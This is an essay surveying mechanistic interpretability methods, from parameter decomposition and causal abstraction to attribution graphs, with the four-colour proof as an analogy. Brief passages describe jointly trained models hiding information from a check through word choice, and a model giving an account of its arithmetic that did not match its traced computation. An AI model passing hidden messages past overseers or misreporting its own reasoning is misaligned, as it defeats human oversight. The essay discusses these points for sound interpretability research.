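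Decomposing a network indirectly tests the assumption that it uses only some of its parts on each input. If it used everything every time, a good decomposition would need most of its pieces on each input, or would reproduce the output badly. Using only 205 pieces out of 10,000 suggests a good deal of modularity. But those 205 don't fully reproduce the model's predictions, and the rest matter when the search removes the wrong ones. The model therefore seems to be partly modular, though it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to the model and how much to the method.

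This is also a weaker kind of modularity than in Simon's building, where the rooms hardly affect one another over a few hours. Pieces that matter on different texts may interact strongly whenever they are active together, so we may still have a complicated system to explain after finding which 205 are active.

Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, hadn't made up his mind about whether a correct division exists when Filan interviewed him about an earlier version of the method. In that interview, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan pointed out that Sharkey's account of why the method works seemed to assume a true decomposition for it to find. Sharkey replied that even someone who had designed a network by hand might reject another person's equivalent description only because it used more parts or more complicated ones. On that view, the best decomposition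 is the shortest adequate one, and two researchers who measure length differently could reasonably disagree about which one that is.

### Training a model to have parts

Researchers can also avoid the problem by training a network that is easier to divide. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models that predict Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages spreading one feature over many neurons.

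The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze every other part of the model at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest intact severely worsened performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

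The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes, such as neurons and the channels that carry information between layers, and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. This explanation is easy to follow, and Gao and colleagues left nothing out of it.

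A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives over 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that it did, even with the whole model running. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. On Woodward's account, an explanation should let us answer what-if questions like these, and this one let the researchers predict the results correctly before they ran the tests.

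Not all the circuits are this clean. The nodes that detect quotation marks have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and other nodes that the simplified description leaves out add 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues doubt that they could have traced this circuit without knowing the task. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, which they had picked because they looked simple.

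*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes single weights as the parts to explain. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Whether this explains ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they will probably never match the most capable models. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

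Studying the parts of a sparse model trained from scratch can explain that model's behaviour. What this shows about an ordinary model depends on whether the two work in the same way, and equal scores can't establish that, because different mechanisms can produce the same scores. Some evidence suggests that they work similarly, since ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, as they would if they too averaged over the tokens. Superposition would give a reason to expect this similarity, because on one version of the idea an ordinary network approximates a much larger, sparser one.

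Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model directly to an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside the ordinary one, with translators at every layer that convert each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

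These are two hand-picked signals in a four-layer model. For now, weight-sparse training mostly replaces ordinary models with ones that are easier to explain, and the translators are a promising but early attempt to explain the originals. Gao and colleagues suggest applying them to narrow behaviours that matter for safety, such as deception, because covering everything a leading model does would take too many resources. They also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case a sparse model would need circuits too large for anyone to examine in full.

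## Testing whether the parts found are the ones the model uses

A decomposition method will divide any network into parts, so researchers have to test whether the model uses the parts it finds. Some tests show only that a piece of information is present somewhere in the network, while others support a claim about the procedure the network follows. It is easy to mistake the first, weaker kind of result for the second.

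### Decoding and ablation

Decoding is the weakest test. A researcher records a layer's activations for many sentences, labels each sentence by whether its subject is plural, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain the information, but the rest of the network may not use it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem with an older one in neuroscience. Scientists can use activity in many parts of the visual system to work out what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorize it. Language models can similarly encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

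Ablation shows that a part makes a difference, but it can understate or overstate how much. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that after they ablated attention heads, later parts of the network partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input. Suppose one head adds 2 points to the score of the right word and a later head adds 0.5. If ablating the first head makes the later one add 1.7 instead, the total falls by only 0.8, which is less than half of what the first head contributed.

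An experiment on zebra finches shows the opposite error. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song immediately, yet birds with permanent damage there soon sing normally again. The sudden silencing seems to have disturbed other regions that depended on its signals.

Silencing parts together can reveal whether one compensates for another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which, as mice prepared to move, activity in an area on each side of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the waiting period. Apparently, either side could maintain the plan and restore the other, which researchers couldn't have learned by silencing only one.

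### Swapping activations

A researcher can learn more by replacing a part's activations with those from another input than by ablating the part. Suppose she runs a model on "the key that Anna lost" and on "the keys that Anna lost", then repeats the first run with one head's output copied from the second. If the model then gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the copied output carried something that makes the model treat the subject as plural. Ablating the head might only have brought the two probabilities closer together.

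The swap doesn't show whether the head carries only the fact that the noun is plural or the whole word "keys", because the result would be the same in both cases. The result also depends on the choice of the second sentence and on how the researcher measures the change in the model's preference.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction uses such swaps to test an entire proposed algorithm. The algorithm must have intermediate variables, and a translation must specify which activations stand for which variable. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

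One example is a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A researcher proposes that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b*, holds *S* in a particular neuron, and then adds *c*. The network answers 6 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for (6, 4, 5). To test the explanation, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but replaces that neuron's activation with the one from the run on (6, 4, 5). If the explanation is right, this sets *S* to 10, so the network should answer 10 + 3 = 13.

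The same swap would give a different answer if the network used another procedure. If the neuron held *b* + *c*, the network would answer 1 + 9 = 10. If it held *a* alone, the answer would be 6 + 2 + 3 = 11, and if it already held the full total, 15. All these procedures add correctly when nothing is swapped, so we can't tell from the network's ordinary answers which one it uses.

In general, for an input *x* and a second input *x*′, the explanation requires that

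*N*(*x*; *L* ← *x*′) = *A*(*x*; *S* ← *x*′).

The left side is the network's output for *x* when the activations at location *L* come from its run on *x*′. The right side is the algorithm's output for *x* when *S* has the value it would have for *x*′. The equation must hold for every pair of inputs, and also when the researcher swaps several variables together. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report how often the two outputs agree.

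The translation does not have to assign each variable to its own neurons. Suppose two neurons hold 2*S* + *c* and *S* + 2*c*, and a later layer adds them and divides by 3. Their values are 9 and 9 for (1, 2, 3), and 25 and 20 for (6, 4, 5). Copying only the first neuron's value from the second run into the first gives (25 + 9)/3, or about 11.3, so the explanation seems to fail. But the researcher can recover *S* by doubling the first neuron's value, subtracting the second's, and dividing by 3. If she converts the first run's values into *S* and *c*, replaces *S* with 10, and converts back, the neurons hold 23 and 16. The network then outputs 13, as the explanation requires.

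### When the translation does the work

This translation is linear, meaning that it only multiplies readings by fixed numbers and adds them. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that without the limit, almost any proposed explanation can pass the test.

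Suppose, for example, that someone claims the network adds *b* + *c* first. If all three inputs can still be recovered from a layer's activations, an unrestricted translation can compute *b* + *c* itself and treat the result as a variable of the network. If the claim is right, the swap above should make the network answer 10. When the translation converts the changed variable back into activations, it can use any activations that make the network answer 10, such as those for the input (4, 4, 2). The explanation therefore passes the test even if the network never computed *b* + *c*.

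Sutter and colleagues proved that this works for any algorithm and network that both solve the task, given a few conditions. The most important are that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activations that lead to it. They argue that language models roughly meet these conditions.

They also trained flexible translations on Pythia, a family of openly released language models. The models had to finish sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango at a bar and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's single variable recorded the order of the names. With these translations, the swaps gave the answers the algorithm required 100 per cent of the time, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear translations, agreement came close to 100 per cent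 only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

However, agreement under the flexible translation was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training data. The translation had probably learned something specific to the training names, so testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose some of these empty matches. Allowing only linear translations also keeps the test from being trivial, but it assumes something about how the network stores information, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues thought their results favoured linear storage but admitted that they couldn't justify this formally.

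### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Many explanations can fit even a simple computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit.

They first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

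Méloux and colleagues also tried starting from an algorithm. They took two algorithms for XOR, "at least one input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For each, they looked for groups of neurons that responded to swaps as that algorithm's variables should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions together reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

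These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four different inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The circuit test was also lenient, because a circuit passed if it worked by itself, even if the deleted parts normally affected the answer. The adversarial ablations of Bushnaq and colleagues are meant to catch such cases. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently but say that someone would have to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

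### Random networks as a control

A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, is a suitable control for a method that finds features, much as a placebo is for a drug. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used this control to test sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread, and on the models as they were before training. For 100 items from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on texts where the item was active, then used the description to judge whether markers in other texts were on the right words.

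In the largest model, descriptions of items from the random networks scored about as well as descriptions of items from the trained one. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every word a new set of random numbers each time it occurred, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common. The scores fell to near chance only in this control.

Text itself may be responsible. Suppose a word's numbers are already a sum of a few directions, *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂. Multiplying by a grid of random weights *W* gives

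*f*₁(*Wd*₁) + *f*₂(*Wd*₂),

which is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. An autoencoder could therefore find a tidy list in a network that had added nothing. Random layers may also strengthen this structure, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

The items in the trained and untrained networks did differ. In the untrained networks, most items responded to one word or a few, even in late layers. One responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes, so it was easy to describe but did not track the word's meaning. In the trained networks, items in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these items still had accurate descriptions.

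Earlier studies had found larger differences between trained and random networks. In 2023 the Anthropic group reported that such scores clearly separated the two in networks with one layer. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks among their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as models grew. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one, perhaps because useful chess concepts, unlike many words, are not rare. The result from Heap and colleagues shows that a high average score for descriptions is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, though they don't claim that autoencoders never do. Researchers should therefore report what the same method finds in a random network.

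### Whether one division has to be right

If many explanations pass the same test, decomposition might seem hopeless. That depends on how the explanations differ.

Some explanations may describe different parts that do the same job. If two lamps are on in a room and either is enough to light it, someone could explain the light by pointing to either lamp, but would be wrong to call it the only source. Similarly, two of the 85 XOR circuits might both operate in the intact network.

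Other explanations predict different results from an intervention. In the swap above, the output should be 13 if the network adds *a* + *b* first and 10 if it adds *b* + *c* first, so a researcher can find out which claim is wrong. If two explanations agree about every possible intervention, the choice between them may be a matter of convenience. For example, physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different quantities but make the same predictions.

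If several divisions pass the same test, that therefore counts against calling any of them the correct one just because it passed. This isn't a reason to reject dividing systems, as long as the test is strict enough for a bad division to fail. With an unrestricted translation, a bad division can't fail, so the result of Sutter and colleagues is more threatening than a large number of circuits.

Different ways of dividing a network can also produce different parts but the same larger structure. According to Hu and colleagues, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that individual features varied between separately trained autoencoders, but the subspaces spanned by groups of features recurred. A subspace is a line, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions. If one autoencoder produces directions at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane and another produces directions at 30 and 120, they share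 no direction, but either pair can describe every point in the plane. The plane is then a better candidate for a part of the network than any of the four directions.

It would help to know when two explanations are equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to check whether two networks follow the same procedure without first describing it. They make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the procedure. They then measure how closely a linear transformation can match one network's activations to another's. The score is close to 1 if a network resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other network only about half the time, and 0 if it always resembles its own variants more.

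They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs of different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and a sorting procedure paired with a counting one averaged 0.01, so the measure also seems to detect partial similarity. But for a trained network, the measure works only if researchers have found the right circuit, since altering a part that matters would change the procedure. It also compares networks, so researchers would have to adapt it to compare rival explanations of a single network.

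### Checking a published circuit

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for moving from test results to claims about mechanisms. These principles can serve as a checklist for assessing one of the best-known circuits in a language model, which Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2022. The circuit uses 26 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 to complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others make later heads draw less on the repeated name, and these later heads copy the other name into the answer.

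The five principles come after a warning that every result depends on how researchers measure it. When Wang and colleagues fixed each head outside the circuit at its average output over similar sentences, the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's usual preference for the right name over the wrong one. Setting those outputs to zero instead could give a different figure.

The first principle is to treat the choice of part as a hypothesis. The circuit is weakest on this principle because Wang and colleagues took attention heads as its parts from the start. Bushnaq and colleagues later found, in another model, that a behaviour researchers usually assign to one head was spread over several.

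The second is to show that the network uses the information found in it, and the evidence for the circuit is stronger here. Wang and colleagues swapped activations between sentences with different names and traced the effects on the model's answer, so their argument does not depend on decoding.

The third task is to establish what a part does, not only that it matters. For the heads that copy names, the researchers checked that passing a name through a head raised the score of that same name. This specific prediction would probably be false for a head with a different role.

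The fourth principle is to work out how the roles depend on one another. When Wang and colleagues ablated the main copying heads together, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent, because backup heads took over the copying. That result alone would have made the main copying heads seem almost irrelevant. The researchers added the backup heads to the circuit.

The last principle is to look for what stays the same under other conditions, and to reconsider the choice of parts if something else is more stable. Later studies found the same circuit in a larger GPT-2, but a different one in the Pythia models, where it was consistent across sizes. Sun and Toneva's scores agree with these findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and only 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva couldn't explain why a few pairs from different families scored higher. The circuit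 is therefore good evidence about how GPT-2 models choose the name, but someone who wants to know how another model does it has to study that model.

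## Putting the parts back together and seeing the whole

The circuit in GPT-2 has 26 attention heads with only a few kinds of role, so one person can keep all of it in mind. Larger explanations are too big for that. Bushnaq and colleagues divided a small language model into 10,000 parameter components. The model needs about 205 of them at each token, and 205 components form 20,910 pairs that could interact. A reader with a correct description of every component might still not see why the model predicts what it does.

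Mathematicians have argued about a similar problem since 1976, when two of them completed a proof that nobody could check by hand.

### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie suspected this in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Appel and Haken, two mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved it by extending a failed proof that the barrister Alfred Kempe had published in 1879.

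Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the one with the fewest countries. He could assume that no more than three countries meet at any point. In such a map with *F* countries, the average number of neighbours is

6 − 12/*F*,

so at least one country has five neighbours or fewer. Suppose it has four. If we shrink it to a point, the map has fewer countries, so four colours must be enough for the rest. The difficult case is when the four neighbours are, in order, red, green, blue and yellow, which leaves no colour for the country itself. Starting from the red neighbour, we follow the chain of red and blue countries connected to it. If the chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, we can swap red and blue along it, which frees red. If it does, it cuts the green neighbour off from the yellow one, so we can swap those two colours on the green side and free green. The map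 therefore never needed five colours. Mathematicians call an arrangement reducible if an argument like this shows that it can't occur in the smallest five-colour map.

With five neighbours, Kempe needed two swaps, and the first can spoil the second. Percy Heawood noticed the mistake 11 years later. Appel and Haken replaced the case of five neighbours with a long list of larger arrangements. They had to show that each arrangement is reducible and that every map contains at least one.

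To show that a list covers every map, they gave each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. The formula for the average makes the total charge exactly 12. Moving charge between countries doesn't change the total, so some country must end up positive, and one can list the surroundings in which this happens. For example, in a map where every country has at least five neighbours, let each country with five give a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more. A country with five neighbours then stays positive only if at least one of them has five or six. A country with seven starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five, and two of those six must touch each other. A country with eight starts at −2 and can receive at most 1.6, and countries with more neighbours fall even further short. Every such map therefore contains two touching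 countries with five neighbours each, or one with five touching one with six.

Neither of these two arrangements is reducible, so Appel and Haken kept changing the rule for moving charge, about 500 times in all. They ended with 1,482 arrangements after using 1,200 hours on three computers. Gonthier writes in *Formal Proof* that each of the largest arrangements has about 20 million cases. The journal's referees checked the movement of charge from Appel and Haken's notes, but they had to run a separate program to check reducibility.

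### Whether it was a proof

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changes what "proof" means. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be convincing, surveyable, and possible to write out in a formal system. The new proof was convincing and could be formalized, but it wasn't surveyable, because nobody could check its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians accepted the calculations because they had empirical reasons to trust the computer. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem mathematicians knew by experience, and that mathematics now included experiments.

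Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking it. A good mathematician's proof doesn't become a different kind of thing because I can't follow it, and Teller thought the same was true if nobody could. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation depends partly on experience, but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper also relies on having copied the digits correctly. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that we know the theorem only through experience, but pointed out that a computer's report may be more trustworthy than a person's. Appel recalled that at one early talk, people over 40 distrusted the computer, while people under 40 distrusted the 700 pages of hand calculations.

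These replies answer Tymoczko's claim about knowledge better than the complaint about surveyability. Secco and Pereira observe that he used "survey" sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it step by step. They borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler, who calls a proof locally surveyable if people can check each step, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is globally but not locally surveyable. A student can learn in an hour why a complete list of reducible arrangements would prove the theorem, even though no one can work through the list.

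An inventory of a neural network has the opposite problem. A researcher can examine any single item but may be unable to say why the items together produce good answers. In this respect, Appel and Haken's 1,482 arrangements are easier to understand than 10,000 well-labelled components, because a short argument shows their purpose.

Mathematicians have since removed most of the doubt about correctness. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, recalls that he and three colleagues tried to check the original proof, soon gave up, and wrote their own. Theirs needed 633 arrangements and 32 rules for moving charge, while the original had 487 rules. In 2005 Gonthier finished a version in which a general-purpose program checks every logical step, including the correctness of the code that handles the cases. He had expected only to test the software, but spelling out every step led him to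 new mathematics. He describes formal proof as a tool that "compels us to understand why a proof works". Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in September on another proof, which also relies heavily on computers and comes with a much faster way to colour maps.

Thurston (1993), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, attributes the controversy over the four-color theorem mainly to a desire to understand the proof, in addition to knowing that the theorem is true, rather than to doubts about correctness. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that being formalizable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. The history supports Thurston. The list of cases shrank by more than half and a machine checked every step, but people who want to know why the number of colors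 is four and not five still have to accept a long list.

### Whether a trained network has a short description

A shorter list was at least possible for maps, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suspect that it is not possible for many trained networks. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe can be played out in 255,168 ways, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have tried for centuries to write down what a strong Go player knows, and no short set of rules comes close, because a few rules help but the many others still matter.

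Lillicrap and Kording argue that a capable network resembles the game of Go because it has absorbed many arbitrary facts about the world. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and in a famous song they are red. Nobody could derive these facts from a principle, and people know roughly 30,000 kinds of object. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks that classified ordinary photographs to fewer than about 100,000 numbers. Those numbers would fill 200 pages at 500 to a page, and Lillicrap and Kording add that people can't make sense of such compressed networks anyway. But the code that defines and trains the network takes fewer than 100 lines. They therefore recommend explaining how a network learns, and advise neuroscientists to do the same for the brain.

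They also describe what would prove them wrong. If researchers found an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, they could use it to write a powerful image classifier or Go player directly, without training one. Nobody has yet written a competitive language model this way, but this only weakly supports the conjecture, since a short description might exist that nobody has found.

The argument is stronger for the information a network stores than for how the network uses it. A telephone directory is also hard to compress, but anyone can quickly learn how it works, because the names are in alphabetical order and each has a number beside it. Lillicrap and Kording allow for a division between compact principles and bulky data, but they look for the principles in the training process. The trained network may contain some too. The networks that learned clock arithmetic did, and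 *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that grokking, the delayed improvement those networks showed, usually comes with a drop in a network's description length. However, clock arithmetic has a short rule to find, while English may have short rules for some tasks, such as closing brackets, and none for others, such as choosing an apt metaphor.

### Clear pieces and an unclear whole

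Even if each piece of a network had a short description, it wouldn't follow that anyone understood the network. A programmer may know how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how a compiler turns Python into instructions for that processor, and how to write Python code that trains a neural network. She understands each level and how it connects to the next, yet she doesn't understand the network she has trained. So if ten thousand researchers each explained one small circuit, they could still leave the hardest work undone, which is combining their explanations into an explanation of the whole network.

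Supporters of decomposition reply that nobody expects understanding the parts to lead automatically to understanding the whole. Engineers build complicated systems out of pieces they understand, and they understand the result because they chose the pieces with that in mind. The designer of an aircraft's navigation display doesn't need to know how the radio works, only what signal it sends and when. Such systems still surprise their makers, though, often where two teams' work meets. A more serious problem is that training isn't designed to produce parts that people can easily understand, and a system built for clarity may be much harder to make than an equally powerful one that nobody understands.

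The programmer understands everything about the network except its weights, which distinguish a network that translates French from one that plays chess. Her case shows that she can understand a machine without understanding what it has learned. Researchers who divide networks hope to provide a good account of the weights, piece by piece, and her case doesn't show whether such an account would give her the understanding she lacks.

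### Tracing one prompt

One way to make assembly manageable is to explain a single answer at a time. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic did this for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using what they call attribution graphs. They first trained a replacement for the model's neurons, a set of 30 million features that each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. For a given prompt, they kept the original attention patterns fixed and added a correction wherever the replacement differed from the model. With both held constant, each feature's direct effect on a later one is a simple product, and these effects can be summed. The researchers drew the features as points and the effects as arrows, deleted the weak ones, and grouped similar features by hand.

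In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". A weaker arrow leads directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model also seems to use a shortcut. To test the route through Texas, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model reasons in two steps here, since a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced "Sacramento".

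The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Reading a graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The corrections represent computation the method doesn't explain. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the original graphs also can't show why a head attended to one word and not another, though the Anthropic group partly addressed this later in 2025. Each graph covers one prompt, so someone who understands the Dallas graph still has to check whether the model answers a question about rivers in the same way.

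*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) points out a drawback of replacing a model this freely. The replacement only has to match the model as a whole, so a single part of the original may correspond to nothing in the graph. Researchers need a further argument to say what a particular layer does.

### Measuring an explanation by its length

If a good explanation makes a long list unnecessary, an explanation's length might measure how good it is. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues applied this idea to proofs about small networks. They trained 151 transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to output the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on how often each network is right.

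The simplest way to construct a proof is to run the network on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Someone who understands the network can write a shorter proof. If the network works by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it, a proof can bound how much attention a smaller number could draw away from a larger one. This involves only 4,096 pairs of numbers, and the result covers many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful account of it gave a tighter bound.

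A wrong explanation is unlikely to do well on this measure, because it doesn't yield a valid proof. The measure is also severe, because a trained network has many small irregularities with no pattern, and a short proof has to allow for the worst case at each one. These worst cases add up from step to step until the guarantee is very weak, which Gross and colleagues consider a central obstacle to using the method on larger networks. A guarantee also needs an exact statement of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most of what people ask a language model.

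Gauderis and colleagues propose a score that doesn't need a right answer. They divide the information needed to describe a model's behaviour into two amounts,

*L*(behaviour) = *L*(explanation) + *L*(behaviour | explanation).

*L* is a length in bits. The last term is the correction needed to recover the exact behaviour from the explanation, so it measures how unfaithful the explanation is. They look for the shortest explanation that keeps this error below a chosen limit. They also require each part's description to be detailed enough to rebuild that part, which rules out descriptions like "this component is a mathematical function" that are true of every component. The rebuilt parts, connected as the explanation says, must then behave like the whole.

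The worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or connection counts as 16. As a single block, the classifier has 256 weights and comes to 2,096 bits. A second version reduces half the inputs to four numbers, which both an animal part and a colour part read, and comes to 1,824 bits. In the third version, the colour part no longer reads those four numbers, which it did not need. This removes eight weights and a connection, which brings the total to 1,744 bits and lets someone explain colour without mentioning animals.

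Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact bit values matter less than the direction of the change. That is true of the last step, which only removes things, but the comparison with the single block depends on how many bits are assigned to each part and connection. The third version has nine of these and the block has three, so if each adds more than about 75 bits, the undivided block is the shorter description. Someone who finds connections hard to keep track of could reasonably set the value that high.

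A short description may also be hard to read, like a compressed computer file. Gauderis and colleagues count the difficulty of interpreting the parts separately, and say that shortening a model's description helps only if the reduction in length outweighs any added difficulty. They have no direct measure of this difficulty, so they rely on choosing a code in which understandable structures are short, and on a conjecture that most of the important behaviour of such a model is understandable. So far they have applied the score only to this constructed example, not to a trained network.

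### Summaries in words

People usually deal with a long list by asking someone to summarize it, and language models can do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys a growing family of methods that explain a network's activations in ordinary language. In Patchscopes, which Google researchers introduced in 2024, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another, where the surrounding text prompts the model to describe what they represent. In LatentQA, from the same year, researchers train a model to answer questions about activations.

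Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) describe a model's activations in words, where a sparse autoencoder uses a list of feature strengths. One model writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from it alone. A vague description would make the reconstruction poor, so this is a stricter test than asking whether the description sounds right.

Even a good reconstruction doesn't show that the description means what it seems to mean. Two models trained together could learn to pass information through word order or an odd choice of synonym. A researcher can check for this by rewording the description and seeing whether the reconstruction gets worse. A description can also contain a false detail that hardly affects the reconstruction, and a reader can't tell it from the true ones. Anthropic researchers have studied a shared space of representations that a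 model can put into words. A summary drawn from that space would leave out any computation elsewhere in the model.

In 2025 Millicent Li and colleagues found a more basic problem with earlier methods of this kind. The describing model could do well on the standard tests without access to the other model's activations, because it could infer the answers from the input text and what it had learned in training. In controlled experiments, its descriptions often reflected its training rather than what the activations contained. Any such method therefore needs a control in which the describing model gets the text but not the activations.

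Asking a model to explain how it reached an answer has the same weakness. The Anthropic group traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the approximate size of the sum while another works out that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. This explanation was fluent and easy to follow, but it didn't match the procedure they had traced.

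### Understanding shared among people and machines

Descartes wanted one mind to run through the whole chain of reasoning. If understanding is the ability to work out what would happen if things were different, a group might have it when none of its members does. No engineer can answer every question about an airliner, but the manufacturer can usually find someone who can answer any given question.

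Mathematicians already depend on this. According to Thurston, a result may take minutes to explain to a colleague in the same subfield, an hour in a talk, and hours or days to learn from a paper. The paper leaves out much of how mathematicians think about the result, so they pass that on by talking to one another, and it can be lost. Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021) describes a proof that Michael Freedman completed in 1981. He convinced the leading experts in his field in person, but his written version had so many gaps that readers could follow it only with help from him or someone he had taught. Forty years later, a group of mathematicians published a book to preserve the proof.

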